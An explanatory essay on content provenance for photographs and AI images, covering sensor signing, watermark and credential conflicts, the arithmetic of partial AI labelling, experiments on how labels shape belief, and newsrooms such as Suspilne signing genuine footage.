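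InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers raised this objection soon after the launch. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, using an AI model whose workings it keeps private. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what Apple expects of its hardware, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. But Gregory (2026) noted in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the analysis looks for photographs of screens. Gregory, who helped develop trusted camera apps at WITNESS and whom Apple briefed before the launch, added that specialist apps have included such checks for some time. An analysis that only checked whether the data came from a real Apple sensor would pass a photograph of a screen taken with one.

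Measuring depth might help detect photographs of screens. A screen is flat, so a camera could record the distance to each part of the scene and sign those measurements along with the picture. A checker could then reject a picture of a street in which every building was half a metre from the lens. The measurements would need the same protection as the pixels, or the owner could replace them. The check would also work poorly for subjects that really are flat, such as documents and posters, and for distant scenes if the sensor has a short range. A forger with more time could project the fake onto a shaped surface.

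Apple's time limits stop a forger from photographing a screen today and claiming to have taken the picture last year, but they don't help when the fake shows something that supposedly happened today. A watermark could also reveal that a photo shows an AI image on a screen, if it survived the camera and the checker looked for it, since a photo of a real scene should not contain an AI company's mark. But Google's detector has missed one photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and there would be no watermark to detect if the forger made the image at home with a generator that doesn't add one.

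### Checks that restrict the owner and checks that inform the owner

In all these cases, the owners tampered with a device that provides information to other people. The false results benefited the owners and harmed other people, much as disabling the copy check benefits a recorder's owner.

Someone who checks incoming pictures on a phone has the opposite interest, because altering the app would fool only the phone's owner. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes a feature that lets Android users press on a photo, video or sound file in a conversation and read its Content Credentials under "How this was made". The feature shows the recorded history but gives no verdict on whether the content is real.

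A checker on the user's own device can be simple and open because it has nothing to protect from the owner. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone app with published code that anyone may change. The 2005 bill on analogue video would not have allowed this for a recorder. The app verifies a manifest on the phone in under half a second, without a server. Green means a valid credential from a trusted issuer, purple a record of AI generation, and red a broken signature chain or a file that no longer matches its record. Orange covers a missing manifest, an expired certificate or a file the app can't read. If there is no manifest, the app sends the picture to an outside service to look for a watermark, so it only partly protects the user's privacy.

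The answer can be wrong even when the owner has good intentions. Novak used Google's Gemini assistant to test a Google-generated picture that showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Nobody had tampered with anything, but Gemini's answer was that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, when the whole scene was fake.

Malicious software is the main exception to the owner's immunity. A harmful browser extension could intercept a correct result from the checker and replace "made with AI" with "taken by a camera", or make a news organisation's genuine footage appear forged. Young and colleagues think operating system makers could protect this kind of check with existing technology. The owner would have no reason to resist that protection.

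The reasoning also fails when one person checks and another relies on the answer. Suppose a landlord advertising a flat shows a tenant the photographs on the landlord's own phone, with a green symbol beside each one. The landlord controls that checker and benefits if it is wrong, as the owner of a recorder does. A tenant who opens the original files on another phone avoids that risk, but still depends on how well the camera that signed them resisted tampering by its owner.

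## What a missing or false label tells the viewer

Someone who presses on a photo in Google Messages is checking where it came from, but most people scrolling through a feed aren't, and most of the posts they see have no label. How much they can infer from a missing label depends on what share of the posts in the feed are AI-generated and what share of those the platform labels.

### The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated

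Let *a* be the share of posts that are AI-generated, and let *c*, for coverage, be the share of those AI posts that have a label. Assume for now that the platform never labels a genuine post by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated is then

a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + 1 − a)

The share of unlabelled posts that are AI-generated is the number of unlabelled AI posts divided by the total number of unlabelled posts, which includes all the genuine ones. If 300 posts in a feed of 1,000 are AI-generated and the platform labels about a third of them, roughly 200 AI posts remain unlabelled among 700 genuine ones, so about 22% of the unlabelled posts are AI-generated.

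| AI share of posts (a) | Share of AI posts with a label (c) | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 22% |
| 30% | 67% | 12% |
| 30% | 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% |

The 30% is only an illustration, but 33% coverage is close to the average that auditors measured in October 2025, and 67% is close to the best platforms' rate in March 2026. At 95% coverage, which no platform has reached in these tests, a missing label would be good evidence that a post was genuine.

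The last row describes posts such as dramatic scenes from a war, where half the pictures are AI-generated and most of their makers have stripped the marks or used a generator that adds none. A missing label barely changes the odds that such a picture is AI-generated. The 10% labelling rate is a pessimistic guess, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of the deepfakes in their searches for sensitive subjects. Even at 33%, an unlabelled picture would have a 40% chance of being AI-generated.

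A platform's average coverage can hide such a subset. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 posts are hostile in this sense, and that 50 of those are AI posts, of which five are labelled. If the platform labels 67% of all AI posts, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI is 12% across the whole feed, as in the table, but 47% in the hostile subset and 8% elsewhere. If engineers then fix every format problem and label all the other AI posts, coverage rises to 85% and the overall chance falls to 6%, but the chance in the hostile subset stays at 47%. Average coverage is a poor guide to pictures that someone meant to pass off as real, and a viewer does better to consider who posted a picture and who would gain from it.

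### Experiments on unlabelled content

By this arithmetic, viewers should trust a picture a little more when it has no label. Researchers worry that viewers will also trust unlabelled fakes more. Similarly, Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made headlines without a warning seem more accurate. They called this the *implied truth effect*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

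Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, three randomly chosen AI images had a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

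A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the two wordings worked equally well. The ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Among these, real photographs gained 0.024 and AI images gained 0.011, though the study was too small to distinguish the AI images' gain from zero.

Much of this spillover was therefore an improvement, because people became more confident in genuine photographs. It was also small, at about two points. Someone who knew that half the posts were AI-generated, and that half of those had labels, should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post was AI-generated from 50% to 33%, but the participants were not told these proportions.

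The same figures give a rough estimate of the coverage below which labels stop helping. If a label lowers belief in a labelled fake by 0.09 and raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.011, the two effects cancel when the platform labels about 11% of the fakes. In the hostile subset, where coverage is 10%, labelling would leave average belief in the fakes almost unchanged. This estimate is uncertain because the 0.011 may be zero, and the spillover onto unlabelled fakes may be weaker in a feed with fewer labels.

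Other experiments disagree about how large the spillover is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two surveys with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic images. It attributed this to two offsetting effects of seeing labels, which made participants take unlabelled images to be more authentic but also made them more sceptical. The evidence for the near-zero overall effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because researchers can randomly assign people to see labels but can't easily assign them to become sceptical.

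Viewers may also mistake an AI label for a judgment on whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

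The labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, which was their main purpose. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But participants who saw labels were worse at accepting true claims illustrated with AI images, and worse at rejecting false claims illustrated with real photographs. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones, on a scale where zero is guessing, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if labels made people think harder about the news.

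The larger surveys also found that labels reduced belief in true posts and willingness to share them. An honest publisher who illustrates an accurate article with a labelled AI image may therefore be believed less, while someone who puts a false caption on an old photograph gets no label and perhaps a little extra credibility. Miscaptioning of this kind is common. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* records a Tanzanian editor's complaint that people recycle videos out of context during crises.

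Participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues still liked the labels, and 76% wanted them on real social media. They also doubted the labels' accuracy. Among those who saw only correct labels, 49% believed that some human-made images were wrongly labeled.

### Labels on genuine pictures

Platforms do make that mistake, and even a low error rate matters where AI content is rare. Suppose a platform labels 67% of AI posts and wrongly labels 1% of genuine ones. In a feed where 30% of posts are AI-generated, about 3% of the labels would be wrong. Among press photographs, of which perhaps 2% are AI-generated, about 40% of the labels would be wrong.

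In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs that people had taken with cameras and only retouched with AI tools. Meta later replaced the wording with "AI info", a tag that links to further details, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note. The new wording doesn't imply that a photograph is fake, but it can cover both a photograph with one blemish removed and a scene that never happened, so viewers have to open the details to tell which they are seeing.

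Phones produce similar errors without any retouching. In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, Vít imagines someone who photographs a concert in poor light. The phone merges several exposures, removes noise and sharpens detail, partly with methods that count as AI. By morning the picture has an "AI info" tag, and a commenter asks whether it is still a photograph. The photographer can explain, but Vít observes that the explanation is always longer than the label.

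Young and colleagues use the term *reversal attack* for deliberately making authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. The trivial AI edit to a real photograph, described in the first section, is an example. They suggest that verification sites show which part of the picture was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer who sees that AI changed only a patch of sky above a protest has no reason to dismiss the protest. This helps only viewers who open the panel, and only if the platform has kept the details.

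They also advise showing the public only high-confidence results by default and reserving weaker signals for forensic investigators. That should reduce the number of false labels, but some AI posts that a weak signal would have caught will appear without a label. To choose a sensible threshold, a platform has to decide which mistake is worse. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants, 48% considered both equally bad, 34% thought unlabelled AI images were worse, and 17% thought wrongly labelled human-made images were worse. A photojournalist might well consider the wrong labels worse.

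### Files whose marks contradict each other

Two kinds of mark on the same file can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, shows how a file can have a valid Content Credential that describes a human edit and an invisible watermark that identifies the file as AI-generated.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and embedded a watermark from Meta's research tools. They then signed the images with one of two manifests. The honest manifest named the model and set the source type to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The misleading one recorded only that "PhotoEditor/2.0" had edited the file, and it omitted the source type, as the C2PA specification permits. The researchers did not need to break any cryptography, because a signature protects only the statements a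 manifest contains.

A checker that reads only the credential would report an edited picture, and one that reads only the watermark would report an AI image. The researchers knew of no working service that compared the credential with the watermark. Their own program compared them and classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including files that they had compressed, cropped by 10% or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

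The perfect score is less impressive because the test conditions were favourable. The team knew which watermark to look for, and nobody tried to remove it. All the underlying images were synthetic, so the test could not measure how often the program would wrongly flag a real photograph. The team also issued its own signing certificate, which a checker using C2PA's trust list would not accept. A real attacker would need an editing program that has an accepted certificate and omits the field.

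Comparing the marks is still worthwhile, since a platform that already reads both can do it with little extra work. But the platform can't tell from a conflict alone which mark is wrong or whether anyone lied. A picture editor can innocently create the same conflict by cropping an AI illustration in software that records only the crop. Researchers have also shown that open-source watermarking tools are vulnerable to attacks that copy a watermark from one image to another, so someone could add an AI watermark to a genuine signed photograph to cast doubt on it. A platform that finds a conflict should therefore tell viewers about it, because choosing either mark would help some attackers.

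### The darknet argument

Critics of copy control had a strong reason to regard partial coverage as useless. In a 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Peter Biddle, Paul England and two co-authors argued that one unprotected copy could supply everyone. Schoen used this argument against the proposals to close the analogue hole. If the internet distributed illegal copies as efficiently as the entertainment companies claimed, he wrote, a few sources could make a work available everywhere, and restricting the average person might have little or no effect on piracy. By this reasoning, even if 99 of every 100 recorders obeyed CGMS-A, the remaining one would be enough to supply everyone.

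A deceptive image, too, has to lose its mark only once, because every repost of the cleaned version is also unmarked. The fake may also need to fool people only briefly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite the generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the stock market. A label added the next day would not have helped anyone who had already sold shares.

The argument applies much less well to everything else in the feed. One leaked copy of a film can replace the film for everyone who might have paid for it, so a single failure can destroy most of the protection's value. Stripping the label from one fake has no effect on the labels of other AI-generated posts. In the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of the 300 AI posts were in the hostile subset. Even if their makers stripped the labels from all 50, the labels on the other 250 would still be correct. Those 250 might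 include advertisements, jokes and fantasy scenes whose makers had no reason to remove the labels, which would still help people who wanted to filter out AI content or know how a picture was made.

Someone who downloads a pirated film prefers it without a flag and won't report the loss, but many people who see a fake whose label has been removed would like to know that it is fake. Once a fact-checker has identified it, a platform can look for other copies and label those too. One way to find them is *fingerprinting*, which compares compact summaries of how pictures look. Young and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-confidence verification and expensive at scale, but useful to investigators in serious cases. Studios had no comparable way to restore the flag on copies that were already circulating.

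Partial labelling has one drawback that partial copy control lacked. A capture card that ignored CGMS-A didn't make compliant recorders work any worse, but a labelled post can make an unlabelled fake beside it slightly more believable. The experiments suggest that this effect is small, which favours labelling the bulk of ordinary AI content, provided that platforms don't present a missing label as a sign of authenticity.

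### Vouching for real media

Since the makers of the most harmful fakes can avoid a restricting marker, publishers could focus on adding vouching markers to genuine material and ask viewers to treat everything else as unknown. The people who add the markers would then want them to survive.

Kodera (小寺, 2026) describes this change of purpose in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine. The article reports on a media provenance summit that the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held in Tokyo on 13 October. People had expected signatures to help expose fakes, Kodera writes, but AI images have become hard to recognise by eye, and the practical problem is now how to sign what is real. Kodera's main example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which had to decide how to respond to wartime disinformation.

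AI-generated videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers saying they will desert have drawn millions of views despite visible technical faults, according to GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion*, an investigation by Agence France-Presse fact-checkers. In October 2026 an expert told the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, in *Новою метою дезінформації стала «когнітивна ерозія»*, that hostile operations increasingly aim at "cognitive erosion" rather than persuading people of anything. If the goal is general doubt, exposing fakes is an incomplete defence, because each exposed fake also gives people a reason to distrust real footage.

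An experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) suggests that this distrust hurts news outlets. In it, 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph believed it was AI-generated. People who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated its quality lower by a similar margin, even when the photograph was authentic. Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so some of the gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet. Labels on the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about a picture's origin.

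The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne started attaching Content Credentials to photographs on its website in July 2026. Readers can open a "cr" mark beside a picture to see who published it and how it has changed. The workflow starts with cameras that sign photographs when they take them, and a BBC engineer quoted by CEETV called it among the first of its kind. Suspilne planned to add audio and video later.

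Suspilne says the project depended heavily on outside help. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two signing cameras and for subscriptions to services that transfer and process the pictures. The certificate company SSL.com donated the certificates, and an engineer from another company helped with the software. A national broadcaster needed all this to start with two cameras, so a local newspaper or a freelance photographer will find it much harder.

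The credential also works best on Suspilne's own site, where readers already know who published the picture. It would be most valuable after someone had copied the picture to a social network, where an impostor could also use Suspilne's logo, but platforms often discard credentials. At a 2025 UN forum session, staff from Suspilne and the Tanzanian outlet Chanzo discussed why they wanted credentials. The session concluded that wider adoption requires support from platforms, according to Digital Watch. At a meeting of provenance specialists in Toronto in April 2026, a newspaper executive was more impatient and urged news organisations to take the lead themselves, IPTC reported.

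Television has further gaps. Broadcasters want credentials to survive "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Sony released the first camcorder to sign video in 2025, but many news sources still use other equipment. Adobe Premiere supports the credentials, while specialist news-editing programs do not, according to Kodera. Video servers and encoders inside the station must support them too. Stations are therefore advised to measure how many credentials survive their production process.

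### The cost to people who cannot sign

Viewers may not leave unsigned pictures in the category of "unknown". Let *v* be the share of genuine posts with a vouching credential. Assume that AI posts have neither labels nor credentials, although forgers have already obtained valid camera signatures for a few fakes. The chance that an unsigned post is AI-generated is then

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − v))

If 30% of posts are AI-generated and none of those have a credential, the chance that a post without a credential is AI-generated is 31% when 5% of genuine posts have one, 46% when half do, and 81% when 90% do. Few genuine posts have credentials today, so a missing one means almost nothing. As signing spreads, a missing credential becomes a reason for suspicion, even of people whose equipment can't sign.

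The worldwide average is misleading here, as it was for labels. If people in a region have only older phones, none of their photographs have credentials, and 30% of the pictures from there are AI-generated, an unsigned picture still has a 30% chance of being AI-generated. A viewer who applied the worldwide figure would put the chance at 81% and would probably dismiss an authentic picture of a massacre. Vít describes a general trap in which platforms can use a credential against the photographer when it exists and may one day treat a missing credential as suspicious. Young and colleagues call for research on how to display provenance and for media education, so that people don't discredit authentic media that lacks it.

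Labeling both AI-generated and human-made content might limit the damage. In fact-checking experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, adding a "verified" label to checked headlines removed the extra credibility that unmarked ones had gained, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way. If viewers often saw both labels as well as unmarked pictures, they might find it easier to treat an unmarked picture as undetermined. But the more common the "human-made" label became, the more viewers would suspect that an unmarked picture had failed to qualify for it.

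A newsroom can also vouch for somebody else's video, because C2PA lets an organisation attach a signed record to existing media. An editor who receives one from a witness with an old phone can check the location, weather and other footage, then sign the video as its publisher. The signature shows viewers that the newsroom stands behind the video, without implying that a secure camera recorded it. Newsrooms already did this checking by hand for footage of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the checking takes time and helps only witnesses who can reach an editor willing to do it.
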